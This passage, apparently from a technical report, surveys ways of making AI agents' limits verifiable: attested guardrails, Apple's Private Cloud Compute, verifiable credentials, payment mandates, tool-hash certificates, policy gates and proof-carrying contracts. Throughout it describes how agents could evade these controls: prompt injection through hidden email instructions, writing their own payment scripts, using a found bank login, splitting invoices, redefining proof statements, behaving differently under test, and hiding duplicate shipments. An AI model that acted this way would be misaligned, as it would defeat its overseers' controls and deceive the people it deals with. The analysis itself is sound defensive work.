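The user can check the document offline. The signature must trace back to the TEE's provider, *m* must match the hash of the published wrapper, and *d* must match the hash of the message and response that the user saw. If all three checks succeed, the response came from the published wrapper.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on platforms such as Telegram. The agent used GPT-5.1 as its language model and ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE service. They tested two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and Loki extracts factual claims from a response and checks them by searching the web. Verification caught all 210 simulated attacks, of which 10 altered the guardrail code, 100 altered the attestation document and 100 altered the response. These results mostly confirm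 that the hashes and signatures work.

| Task | Ordinary server | Inside the TEE | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Times varied widely between runs, so the percentages are rough. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a typical small server for the same agent, mainly because the TEE has to hold the whole system in memory. That is about 1,700 dollars a year, which a company that pays invoices of several thousand euros could easily afford.

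Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of unsafe content and Loki caught 81 percent of false claims, so a harmful response can come with a valid proof. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail to find ways around it. If the wrapper has a security flaw, the unmeasured agent might run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code. They also want users to insist on guardrails that the research community considers best practice, because few users can judge a guardrail for themselves.

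Two details of the test system further limit what it proves. The wrapper contacted Llama Guard 3 over the internet on an outside service, so the attestation covered the code that made the request, but the user had to trust the service to have used the right model. The version that attached proofs to chat messages also left the user's message out of the hash, so a developer could present an attested "no" as the answer to a different question.

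### What a matching measurement leaves open

A matching measurement supports the claim that particular code ran. Two further claims that people could easily infer from it need separate evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| This code ran | A signed measurement that matches the reference value |
| This code enforces the constraint | Review and testing of the code and its settings |
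| The agent had no other way to act | Control over every route by which the action could happen |

A payment program that checks single payments but not running totals would pass every attestation and still fail to catch an invoice split into smaller payments. A competent programmer could find this omission by reading the code, because the program is short and its rule is simple.

Nobody can review a language model in the same way. If the company attests to the whole agent, the measurement can show that release 3.2 is running, but an email with hidden instructions could still make the agent overpay. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as the difference between code integrity and intent integrity, since a TEE will correctly run a hijacked agent. The company would do better to attest to the payment program and design it assuming the agent may misbehave.

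Attestation helps much less with the promise never to deceive a supplier. A guardrail like Loki can search the web for public facts, but it won't find what the company paid another supplier last week. The company could attest to a program that checks quoted prices against invoices, but that would cover only part of the promise.

Even a flawless payment program can't stop the company from starting a second agent, or an employee from paying through the bank's website. The bank could block such payments by accepting only orders signed with a key that exists solely inside the TEE. The attestation would have to include the matching public key, so that the bank knows which program holds the private key.

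### Apple's limits on its own use of data

Apple has tied a company-wide declaration to attested software. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles AI requests that are too demanding for the model on a user's iPhone or Mac. In the 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised that it would use people's data only to fulfil their requests, that it would keep none of it after responding, and that nobody other than the user could see it, including Apple staff with administrative access.

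Any cloud company could promise not to store requests, but outsiders normally couldn't tell if a later version of its software began storing them. Apple has each customer's device check the server's software, so users don't need to know that attestation exists. Apple publishes the measurement of every production build in a transparency log, and the device encrypts each request so that only servers with a logged measurement can read it.

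However, a phone might trust a new build for up to three months before researchers can inspect it. Apple promised to publish each build within 90 days of logging its measurement, or when the related software updates are available, if that is sooner. If researchers later find a fault, the log shows that Apple had approved that build.

Apple also removed features that would make the promise easy to break. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and they discard the encryption keys for stored data at every restart. The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that the promise can hold if the service only runs models, but that training a model on the requests would leave traces of them in the model's weights.

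In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* kept the same requirements but said the new servers would move gradually towards full protection during a summer preview. A promise about Private Cloud Compute as a whole can therefore cover servers with different levels of protection. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple planned to publish an updated security guide later in the year.

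### What outsiders have been able to verify

Apple gives researchers the server software for Private Cloud Compute, some of its source code, and a virtual environment that simulates a server on a Mac. It also pays for reports of security flaws. Apple said in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* that these tools let anyone verify the service's critical privacy features. Outsiders have so far confirmed some of Apple's claims.

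In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) analysed the software on Apple devices and sent their own requests to the service. They confirmed that the devices use the protocol Apple describes, and found that responses did not depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with the servers keeping nothing from those requests, but the test could not detect a stored copy that never affects a response.

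They also noted that Apple publishes neither the full source code nor reproducible builds. Researchers can check that a published program matches its logged measurement, but they can't compile the program themselves to confirm that it came from the published source. Where the source is unpublished, they have to work out what the program does from the compiled file, which is slow and can miss things.

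Some checks in the live service also differed from Apple's description. The service authorizes requests with tokens meant to hide the user's identity. Dittmar and colleagues could use a "one-time" token two to five times. They could also swap in tokens from another Mac, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should prevent this. The servers skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code. These lapses mainly affect who may use the service, not what happens to people's data, but they show that people can't learn what a running system does from its published source code alone.

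A flaw that Apple fixed in 2026 exposed a gap in the attestation of its Private Cloud Compute servers. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reported a researcher's finding that an attacker could add files to a server and make an approved program send information about AI requests, such as the length of a prompt, to an outside machine. The attestation covered the approved software but not the added files, so an altered server could look identical to a clean one. Apple paid the researcher a reward of 150,000 dollars. The researcher tested the attack only in Apple's simulated environment, and in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, Apple wrote that an attacker would have needed "a privileged network position".

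The purchasing company would have the same weakness if it kept the 5,000-euro limit in a separate settings file. Someone could raise the limit to 50,000 euros without changing the payment program's hash, so the measurement has to cover every file that can affect the limit.

### Attackers who can reach the machine

Attestation depends on keeping the attestation key secret. Anyone who extracts it can forge evidence, for example by making an ordinary laptop appear to be a protected server running the approved payment program. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a machine on its own premises but not an identical one that somebody else owns.

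In 2025 several academic teams showed that attackers with physical access could defeat the protections of TEEs on Intel and AMD server chips, and in some cases extract attestation keys. Both companies replied that the protections were not designed to stop such physical attacks. A relying party therefore needs to know who can physically reach the server. In the payment-limit example, that could be the company whose promise the bank wants to check. A server at a large cloud provider is safer, since the provider has little reason to help one customer overpay a supplier. Jin and colleagues similarly ask users to trust Amazon.

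Apple prepares for physical attacks by taking detailed images of each server's components before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors the checks that follow. Apple (2026) also published a SOC 3 report, which publicly describes a company's internal controls, on the system that prepares these servers for use. In Google's data centres, Apple bases attestation of components that could leak user data on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor's chip should not be enough to fake an attestation.

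Apple also limits what an attacker could gain from a single server. Each device encrypts its request for a small group of servers, and the system that picks the group has no access to the sender's identity. An attacker who controlled one server would see a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose. This protects privacy well, but it would not protect the payment limit, because the company needs only one server with forged evidence to make an unapproved payment. If the bank ran the payment program on its own machines, it would no longer need attestation, but the suppliers would have to trust the bank.

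## Verifiable credentials that state an agent's limits

Verifiable credentials let strangers rely on an agent's limits without inspecting the agent, provided that a party they already trust has vouched for those limits. For example, a supplier abroad may never have heard of a company but may well know its bank. If the bank signs a statement that the company's purchasing agent can't pay more than 5,000 euros without approval, the company can show that statement to any supplier.

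Suppliers have a reason to ask about the payment limit. If the agent orders goods for 8,000 euros, the company might later refuse to pay because nobody approved the order. A supplier that knows the limit can ask for approval before shipping.

### Issuer, holder and verifier

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a general format for such credentials. Version 1.0 became a standard in 2019 and version 2.0 in 2025, according to Dublin Core's *Verifiable Credentials*. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024) uses university degrees as an example. The university (the issuer) signs a claim about the graduate (the subject). The graduate is also the holder, who keeps the credential and presents it to others. An employer that checks it is the verifier.

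A credential's holder and subject can differ. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023) gives the example of a parent who holds a credential about a child. The purchasing company could likewise hold one about its agent. Machines can play any of the roles, so a supplier's agent could check the credential.

### A credential for the payment limit

The bank's credential might contain these fields, with invented details.

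| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's bank |
| Subject | Purchasing agent, release 3.2, operated by the company under its registered name |
| Agent's public key | Begins 5f20 |
| Claim | No payment above 5,000 euros leaves account 4417 on this agent's order unless the named person has approved the payee and the amount |
| Basis | The bank's payment system enforces the limit |
| Valid | 1 January to 31 March 2027 |
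| Revocation | Position 20,481 in the bank's status list |
| Proof | The bank's signature over all the other fields |

1. The bank confirms the company's legal identity and sets its payment system to hold larger orders until the named person approves them.
2. It signs the credential and sends it to the company.
3. A new supplier asks the agent to prove its limit and sends a nonce. The agent returns the credential and signs the nonce with its own private key.
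4. The supplier's software looks up the bank's public key in a registry and checks the bank's signature. It also checks the agent's signature on the nonce, the dates and the status list.
5. The supplier decides whether this bank and this claim are good enough for its purpose.

The signed nonce stops anyone who copies the credential from posing as the agent. W3C lets each verifier set its own rules for accepting credentials, so a supplier that doesn't trust the bank can reject a credential that passes every technical check.

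To revoke the credential, the bank changes the bit at position 20,481 of the list. The supplier downloads the whole list, so the bank can't tell which credential the supplier is checking. W3C's standard for these lists requires at least 131,072 positions, which take up only 16 kilobytes before compression.

Revocation helps only suppliers that recheck the credential. If the bank revokes it on 4 March, a supplier that last checked it in January won't know. The expiry date limits the damage, because the supplier can rely on the credential only until 31 March. Shorter validity periods are safer, but the bank has to renew the credential more often.

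The company may not want to show every supplier its account number. Selective disclosure lets it reveal some fields and hide others. In a common version, the bank makes a separate cryptographic commitment to each field, like the one that could hide the company's internal threshold of 4,200 euros. The bank then signs the list of commitments instead of the fields. The company sends the supplier only the fields it wants to reveal, with their random strings, and the supplier checks them against the signed list.

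Selective disclosure can also mislead. If the bank put an exception for urgent orders in a separate field, the company could reveal the limit and hide the exception. The bank should therefore keep a limit and all its exceptions in one field.

Another kind of signature, BBS+, lets a holder prove a fact about a hidden value, such as that the threshold is below 5,000 euros. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) timed the use of BBS+ to reveal 6 of 16 fields. Creating the proof took 14.7 milliseconds and checking it took 13.8 milliseconds, compared with 0.097 milliseconds to check an ordinary certificate. Both methods are fast enough for a payment.

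### Declared, granted, tested or enforced

An issuer can sign four quite different claims about the same limit.

| Claim | Who can make it | What the issuer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The company declared the limit | The company, or anyone who saw the declaration | A copy of the declaration |
| The company gave the agent authority only up to the limit | The company | The right to give that authority |
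| The limit held in tests | A testing laboratory | Access to the agent and records of the tests |
| A system enforces the limit | Whoever runs that system, or an auditor who inspected it | Control or inspection of the routes by which the agent can pay |

All four produce equally valid signatures, so software that checks only the signature will treat a bare declaration like an enforced limit. The "basis" field in the bank's credential is meant to prevent this confusion. W3C's format also has an optional field for listing the evidence the issuer examined.

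Only an issuer with evidence should claim that a limit was tested or that a system enforces it. The bank has that evidence for the company's account with it but not for the company's accounts elsewhere, so it names the account in the credential.

A laboratory could test an agent's promise never to deceive a supplier, but no issuer could honestly certify that a system enforces it. If the agent lies in a share *p* of negotiations, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal no lie is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 300 tests without a lie, the laboratory can say with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 1 percent. An agent that negotiates 2,000 times a year could still deceive suppliers in almost 20 of those negotiations. The 1 percent limit assumes that the agent behaves in real negotiations as it did in the tests, but a model that recognizes tests may not.

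A credential is also only as reliable as the issuer's checks. TRUSTe often skipped its checks, and the company being checked usually pays for them. Suppliers should give more weight to an issuer that loses money if its claim is false, such as a bank that has agreed to refund unapproved payments.

### Agent cards, payment mandates and on-chain registries

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agent identity standards among the areas that still need work. Several existing schemes cover part of the problem, but none was designed mainly to state what an agent will not do.

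| Scheme | Who signs | What it can establish about the payment limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | The agent's operator | The company declared it | Published protocol, with optional signatures |
| AP2 payment mandate | The person or company that gives the authority | The company granted it, and payment providers check it | Version 0.2 since April 2026, with early pilots in July |
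| ERC-8004 registry entry | Whoever registers the agent | The company declared it, or a validator tested it | Proposed in August 2025, live on Ethereum since January 2026 |

An agent card is a file that describes an agent's skills and how to reach it, so that other agents can find it. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025. A signature on the card shows that nobody has altered it, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authority to other protocols. The company could add its payment limit to the card as an extension. A supplier's agent could then read the limit, but it would still be relying on the company's own claim.

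ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone can register an agent and receive a token that points to a file describing the agent. Customers can add feedback, and validators can record the results of their checks. The blockchain preserves these entries, but it doesn't show whether the description is accurate or the feedback is genuine. The standard has no dedicated field for prohibitions, so a supplier checking an agent's limit would have to rely on whichever validator had tested it.

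Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to a credential for the payment limit. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. Under AP2, ordinary code must check each payment, and a person must consent on a screen that no language model controls.

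With AP2, a manager could sign an "open" payment mandate with a maximum of 5,000 euros, a list of permitted payees, an expiry date and the agent's public key. When the agent finds goods for 4,000 euros, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and attaches the open one. The payment provider releases the money only if the purchase satisfies every condition. An order for 8,000 euros would fail this check, so the named person would have to sign a closed mandate for it directly. The supplier receives a separate mandate about the goods and may never see the 5,000-euro limit.

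The maximum applies to each payment. The company can add a total budget, but the provider then has to track earlier payments. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so 5,000 euros is written as 500,000, but one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50. Two programs that read the unit differently would apply limits that differ by a factor of 100.

A payment mandate gives permission, which is weaker than a promise not to do something. It doesn't rule out a second mandate with a higher maximum, or a payment outside AP2. The protocol began with card payments, and its documentation still lists real-time bank transfers as future work, which matters for a company that pays invoices from a bank account.

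Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for login standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reported that the alliance set up two groups in April 2026 to develop standards for agents. Deployment seems slower. In late July, a tracker by Lumar (2026) listed many partners but no verified production deployment by a third party.

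### New tools under an old credential

Suppose an employee connects the purchasing agent to a second payment service in February. The bank's credential still passes verification because its signed fields haven't changed. Zhou calls this silent capability escalation and proposes a certificate that stops working when an agent's tools change.

The certificate names the model's provider and version and includes a hash of the agent's tool list:

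*H* = SHA-256(name, version, code hash and permissions of every tool).

The certificate contains *H*, a hash of the agent's tools computed with SHA-256, a widely used hash function. Before the agent gets access to anything, software recomputes *H* from the agent's current tools and refuses access if the result differs from the value in the certificate. A person or organization must then authorize the new set of tools. The hash doesn't cover conversations or memories, so ordinary work leaves the certificate valid.

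Zhou tested the design on a team of five AI agents that did research and wrote reports, using real calls to Claude models. It caught all seven staged attacks, which included an added tool, a tool with altered code and a cheaper model in place of the certified one. It raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks and added about 10 milliseconds to a run of roughly a minute. With only 90 such runs, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.3 percent per run.

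OAuth, a common standard for giving programs access to online accounts, detected none of the seven attacks. This is limited evidence that the new design is better, because OAuth was never meant to track an agent's tools and Zhou chose attacks that the new design was built to detect. The test shows that the checks work as intended, but not how well they would work against an attacker who knows about them.

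Such an attacker has several ways around the hash. For tools with secret source code, the hash covers only the public description, so a provider could change the code unnoticed. An agent with a tool for running code could write itself a new payment script without changing its tool list. Because the check runs on the company's own machines, the company could also give it an old tool list. A supplier would need hardware attestation to rule this out.

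Frequent tool updates create a further problem. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. These take negligible computing power, but few managers would review 520 changes carefully. Zhou suggests automatic renewal and certificates that accept a range of tool versions. Both save work by letting some changes through without review, so the company shouldn't use them for payment tools.

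Tying a credential to a model version is hardest when another company hosts the model. A company that runs its own copy can hash the weights, but the provider of a hosted model could change the model without renaming it. Zhou proposes rerunning the declared model on recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. If 50 such checks all match, the formula used for the deception tests gives 99 percent confidence that any substitute model diverges on at most about 9 percent of inputs. These checks would expose a crude substitution but could easily miss a model that misbehaves only on large invoices.

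Rerunning also requires a model that gives similar answers each time. Zhou repeated prompts with the randomness setting at zero and found that Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched each other at 98.7 percent of character positions on average, while Kimi K2.5's matched at 16.9 percent.

### A new name after a breach

An agent that loses its credential for breaking its limit can return the next day under a new name and key, with a clean record even if its software is identical. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies. A hash of the weights doesn't help much in recognizing the returning agent, because an honest company may be running the same model.

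Keys also don't reliably identify individual agents. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 percent of organizations give their agents separate identities, and 45.6 percent run them on shared keys. A supplier that sees a shared key can't tell which of a company's agents it is dealing with. In ERC-8004, an agent's owner can transfer its token, so a dishonest buyer could acquire the agent's good reputation along with it.

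Penalties that work through reputation are weaker when new identities are easy to get. In the condition *G* < *q* × *L*, the reputational part of the loss *L* can't exceed the loss from starting again under another name. If a new key is free and suppliers treat newcomers like everyone else, that part is close to zero.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem for online communities in 2001. They found that where people can change names freely, some distrust of newcomers is hard to avoid, and this disadvantages honest newcomers. A supplier could likewise accept only small orders from an unknown agent at first. Friedman and Resnick also suggested that a trusted intermediary give each person a single pseudonym that they can't replace, which would preserve privacy while preventing people from starting over under a new name.

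Agents that act for companies need less privacy, so their credentials can name the legal entity responsible. The issuer would check the company's registration and sign its registration number together with the agent's key. Suppliers could look up a company's earlier breaches, and a new release or key would not hide the payment of 8,000 euros. The company would also remain liable under its contracts whatever it called the agent.

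The owners could still close the company and found another. This is slower and more expensive than generating a key, but could be worthwhile if the gain is large. Banks are well placed to notice, because money-laundering rules generally require them to identify the people who own a business customer. A bank could then refuse to issue a new credential to the same owners under a different company name.

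## Blocking forbidden actions before they run

A bank that refuses to issue a new credential and an escrow agent that pays out a stake both act after the breach, when it may be too late. If the purchasing agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, a payment can't undo the disclosure. Ciliberto and colleagues add that a penalty may not deter an agent, even if the law made the agent liable. They conclude that agreements with agents need enforcement that prevents breaches, whatever the agent's goals. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, takes the same view and would allow an action only after someone has formally verified that it is safe.

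The point about penalties is weaker than the one about irreversible harm, because a stake still gives the company that runs the agent a reason to block forbidden actions. Prevention matters most where nobody could repair the damage or the declarer couldn't afford to pay for it.

### Policy gates and the cases their authors miss

The usual way to block an action is a policy gate, which checks each requested call against a set of rules. The gate in *Agentao* (2026) can allow a call, deny it or refer it to a person. The last option suits the payment limit, because the gate could hold a payment of 8,000 euros until the named person approves it.

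A gate also needs reliable facts. An agent that misreads an email may wrongly report that the manager approved a payment. *NOMOS* (2026) therefore describes a gate that takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the model's own claims.

Some gates use fixed code and others ask a second language model, as the survey of earlier systems in *Think Before You Act* (2026) shows. Fixed code is much faster, deciding in microseconds. When *NOMOS* reimplemented a model-based gate and ran it on 250 simulated airline conversations, the gate made 347 extra model calls and lengthened the average simulation by 74 percent. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), short Python checks also raised task success on a benchmark, because some of the forbidden calls they blocked would have changed the database in ways that made the task impossible to complete.

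The weakness of a policy gate is that its author has to think of every harmful case in advance. In an example from *Google schickt Z3-Beweiser gegen KI-Sicherheitsregeln*, a German trade article, an engineer writes a rule for network requests that assumes every port number is either at most 80 or above 1024, and so overlooks ports 81 to 1024. In August 2026, Google announced a tool that searches all possible inputs for such gaps, whereas ordinary tests try only a few. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes similar work at Nvidia on changes to an agent's permissions. These tools can show that a rule has a gap, but someone still has to specify what the rule should achieve.

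Other gaps arise because the rule's author considered too few kinds of action. A rule for the payment tool won't stop an agent that writes its own payment script. *Tether* (2026) addresses this by running the agent in a sandbox and tracking its processes, files and network calls. Checking one call at a time also doesn't reveal where an email's contents came from. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) records which messages and tool results influenced each action. With this record, the purchasing company could block emails to one supplier that draw on another supplier's quote.

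### From proof-carrying code to proof-carrying contracts

Proof-Carrying Contracts, which Ciliberto and colleagues proposed in October 2026, make the agent that wants to take an action responsible for justifying it. The idea comes from operating systems. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered how a kernel, the core of an operating system, could safely run a program from an unknown source. The kernel publishes a safety policy, the program comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof. Necula developed this approach, known as proof-carrying code, in a 1997 paper. It works because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

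Proof-carrying code needs one proof for a whole program, but nobody can prove in advance what a language model will do, so Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof for each action instead. Their main example is a contract between a family and a travel agency whose AI agent the family can't inspect.

| Part of the contract | What it does | In the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | State what must hold at every moment | Spend at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 |
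| Goal | States what counts as finishing the job | Confirmed rooms for three nights and a granted visa |
| Tools | Give the agent its only ways to act | Rate a hotel, book it, download mail, send the passport, settle |
| Tool models | Describe everything that each tool might do | A booking may cost up to the stated amount, including fees |
| Expert | Makes judgements that no formula can | A language model with a fixed prompt rates hotels from photos and reviews |
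| Escrow | Secures the agency's payment | 300 euros, separate from the travel budget |

The agent works inside the Airlock, a sandbox that holds the escrow and the passport and controls every tool. Anyone can host the Airlock, because both parties use remote attestation to confirm which software it runs.

1. The agent requests a tool call and attaches a proof.
2. The Airlock forms the obligation, the exact statement that the proof must establish, from the clauses, the tool's model and the information the agent has seen.
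3. A proof checker tests whether the proof establishes the obligation.
4. If it does, the Airlock performs the call and returns the result. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message and can correct the proof or choose another action.

To finish, the agent requests settlement and submits a proof that it has reached the goal. The Airlock then pays the agency without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the escrow.

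The obligation says that for every state *s* that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent has seen,

the tool model allows at least one state *s*′ after *s*, and every *s*′ it allows satisfies the clauses.

The states *s*′ include those in the middle of a call, so a booking can't exceed the budget even briefly. There must be at least one such state because, if the model didn't cover a call, it would list no outcomes, and the claim that every outcome is acceptable would be trivially true. Prices and messages can also change while the agent looks for a proof. Each request therefore states how many of the Airlock's own routine control steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof has to cover every change that the models allow during those steps.

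The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove, because the agent could otherwise prove something easier. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which agents altered the notation in a proof-submission system. If an agent can redefine a difficult statement to mean "true", it needs only a trivial proof.

### One booking accepted and one rejected

The travel clauses can be written as

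*B*(*x*) ⇔ *x*.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ *x*.discl ⊆ {consulate} ∧ ∀(*h*, *n*, *m*) ∈ *x*.booked: *x*.rating(*h*) ≥ 7.

Here *x* is the current record of the task, *x*.spent is the money committed so far, and *x*.discl is the set of recipients who have received the passport. Each booking (*h*, *n*, *m*) lists a hotel, a night and an amount. The symbol ∧ means "and", ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second, and ∀ means "for every".

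Suppose the agent has committed no money and the expert has rated Hotel Aurora 8. The agent asks to book Aurora for the first night for 900 euros. Spending stays at 0 if the booking fails and rises to at most 900 euros if it succeeds, so it is below 2,000 either way. The passport hasn't moved, and the rating of 8 is at least 7. The clauses hold in every case, so the agent can prove the obligation and the Airlock makes the booking.

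The agent would rather book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. A night there costs 260 euros, well within the budget, but the expert rated it 5. The request could result in a confirmed booking at a hotel rated below 7, so the obligation is false and has no valid proof. The Airlock rejects the request without any information about the commission. It would also reject an attempt to send the passport to an address planted in an email, without having to detect that the address was planted.

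A policy gate might protect the same budget by capping each night at 600 euros. That rule would reject a first night at 900 euros even if the next two cost 500 each, although the total of 1,900 is within the budget. A better rule could add each booking to a running total, so this example overstates the advantage of proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that a gate can apply the exact rule whenever someone has worked it out and a program can decide it. Proofs have a clearer advantage for constraints that no program can decide in every case.

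### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. A second theorem is that the contract can end in only three ways: it never starts, it settles after the agent has reached the goal, or it terminates for an agreed reason. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. Nothing guarantees that the agent finishes its work, because it can fail to find any proofs, and so book no hotels, without breaking a clause.

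These results depend on several assumptions, and the four below matter most to a relying party.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| True tool models | Each model covers everything its tool can do | The bank charges a fee that the model leaves out |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent finds a working bank login |
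| Correct proof checker | The checker never accepts an invalid proof | A programming error lets one through |
| Adequate contract | The clauses express what the parties meant | The limit covers single payments, and the agent splits an invoice |

The Airlock must also run its published procedure correctly and keep records that match the world.

The correctness of the proof checker is probably the safest of these assumptions. Ciliberto and colleagues use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose checker has a small core. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists several independently written versions of that core, and disagreements between them can expose errors. If the Airlock requires several versions to accept each proof, a false obligation can get through only if all of them are faulty.

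Ciliberto and colleagues provide formal definitions and machine-checked proofs in Lean 4, though the paper doesn't list which results the proofs cover. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that a real bank behaves like its model or that a sandbox has no vulnerabilities. Those claims need other evidence, such as tests of the bank's service and a review of who can use its credentials.

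The paper reports no test with any agent. The travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues leave a practical evaluation to later work, and they want it to count rejected calls as well as violations, because a system that rejected every call would have no violations.

### The purchasing agent's two promises

The payment limit fits this design well. The Airlock keeps a ledger of payments and a record of approvals from the named person. The clause is

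for every payment (*supplier*, *amount*) in the ledger: *amount* ≤ 5,000, or the approvals include (*supplier*, *amount*).

If the agent requests 8,000 euros without approval, the resulting ledger could break the clause, so the agent can't prove the obligation. Once the named person has approved the payment, the agent can prove the obligation by pointing to the approval.

For payments, Ciliberto and colleagues have the Airlock enter each amount in the ledger before it sends the instruction to the bank, because the bank might pay before its confirmation arrives. A crash can then leave an entry without a payment, but not a payment without an entry. The argument from the ledger to the actual money is a chain of inequalities:

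amount charged ≤ limit sent to the bank ≤ amount in the ledger.

The Airlock can enforce the second inequality, but only the bank can enforce the first. If the bank may add a fee of up to 20 euros, the ledger has to include that fee. A payment of 4,990 euros then needs approval.

The company would gain little from using proofs for this promise alone. A few lines of code at a bank or policy gate could compare the amount with 5,000 and check for an approval. Proofs become more useful when a contract combines many conditions or the agent needs freedom to change its plan.

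The promise never to deceive a supplier needs an expert to judge whether each email is honest. The parties could choose a language model and a prompt for this when they sign the contract, and allow the agent to send only emails the model approves. With access to invoices, the model could have caught the false soda price in the vending-machine test. But the proof would show only that the model approved the email. The contract treats the model's verdict as the truth, so if the model misses one lie in five, the agent can send those lies with valid proofs.

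An agent can also manipulate the expert. The Airlock stores each verdict, so the agent can't get a new one by resubmitting the same email, but it could reword the email until the expert approves it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest limiting such attempts and testing the expert on difficult examples before the parties sign. Neither measure helps when the agent deceives by staying silent, as a model in the vending-machine test did when it hid duplicate shipments, because silence involves no tool call for the Airlock to block. Instead of defining deception, the parties must choose an expert, which is more practical but no less open to dispute.

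### When the contract misses the point

The Airlock enforces what the parties wrote, even if they meant something else. The parties to a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but forget to require matching dates, so every booking could satisfy the clauses and still leave the family with a useless trip. The payment clause above has a similar fault. It lets the agent pay the same 8,000-euro invoice twice on one approval, because it doesn't limit an approval to one payment.

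Mistakes of this kind matter more as proofs become easier to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that AI has brought about this change, so the hard part is now stating the right property and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the two faulty contracts support their point.

Ciliberto and colleagues propose AI systems that would draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that obey the wording but defeat its purpose. Such a system might show the family that their wording allows a hotel booking for the week after the flight. This seems promising, since people often recognize a bad outcome more easily than a missing condition. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for these contracts, and a party might still slip in a clause that favours itself.

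Proofs also don't remove the need for foresight. Someone writing a policy gate has to foresee which permitted actions could cause harm, while a proof-carrying contract requires its writers to foresee everything that its tools might do. This work is easier to share, because one careful model of a bank's payment service could serve many contracts. A model can err on the safe side by including outcomes that never happen, but if it includes too many, the agent will be unable to prove that ordinary payments are safe.

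### The work of finding proofs

The agent must find a proof before the Airlock will act, but no general method can decide for every obligation whether it is true. A payment limit needs only simple arithmetic, which existing software can handle. A clause about hidden information or long chains of events could take much longer to prove, possibly more than the time allowed. If an invoice is urgent, the delay may cost the company a late fee. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reusing proven facts about common tools and having a separate AI prover find the proofs, but they give no figures for time or cost.

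Reusable proofs also need maintenance. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but a newer version of the proving software could no longer verify it. He expected the repair to take several days, then gave the job to an AI agent. A proof for a single payment avoids this problem because the Airlock uses it once, but the facts shared by thousands of such proofs would need maintenance.

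### Actions that never reach the gate

No proof requirement can stop an action that bypasses the Airlock. Suppose the purchasing agent finds a bank login in an old email and pays 8,000 euros directly. The ledger still satisfies the clause, but it omits this payment. Ciliberto and colleagues considered including such direct payments in the tool models. But a forbidden payment could then occur during any call, so no call would have a valid proof and the Airlock would reject them all. Their solution is to isolate the agent and keep the bank credentials where only the Airlock can use them.

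If the agent's language model runs on an outside provider's computers, the provider receives whatever the agent reads, even when the Airlock checks every tool call. The travel contract prevents this for the passport by hiding its contents from the agent. But the purchasing agent can't negotiate without reading prices, so its contract would have to name the provider as a permitted recipient or require the model to run on protected hardware.

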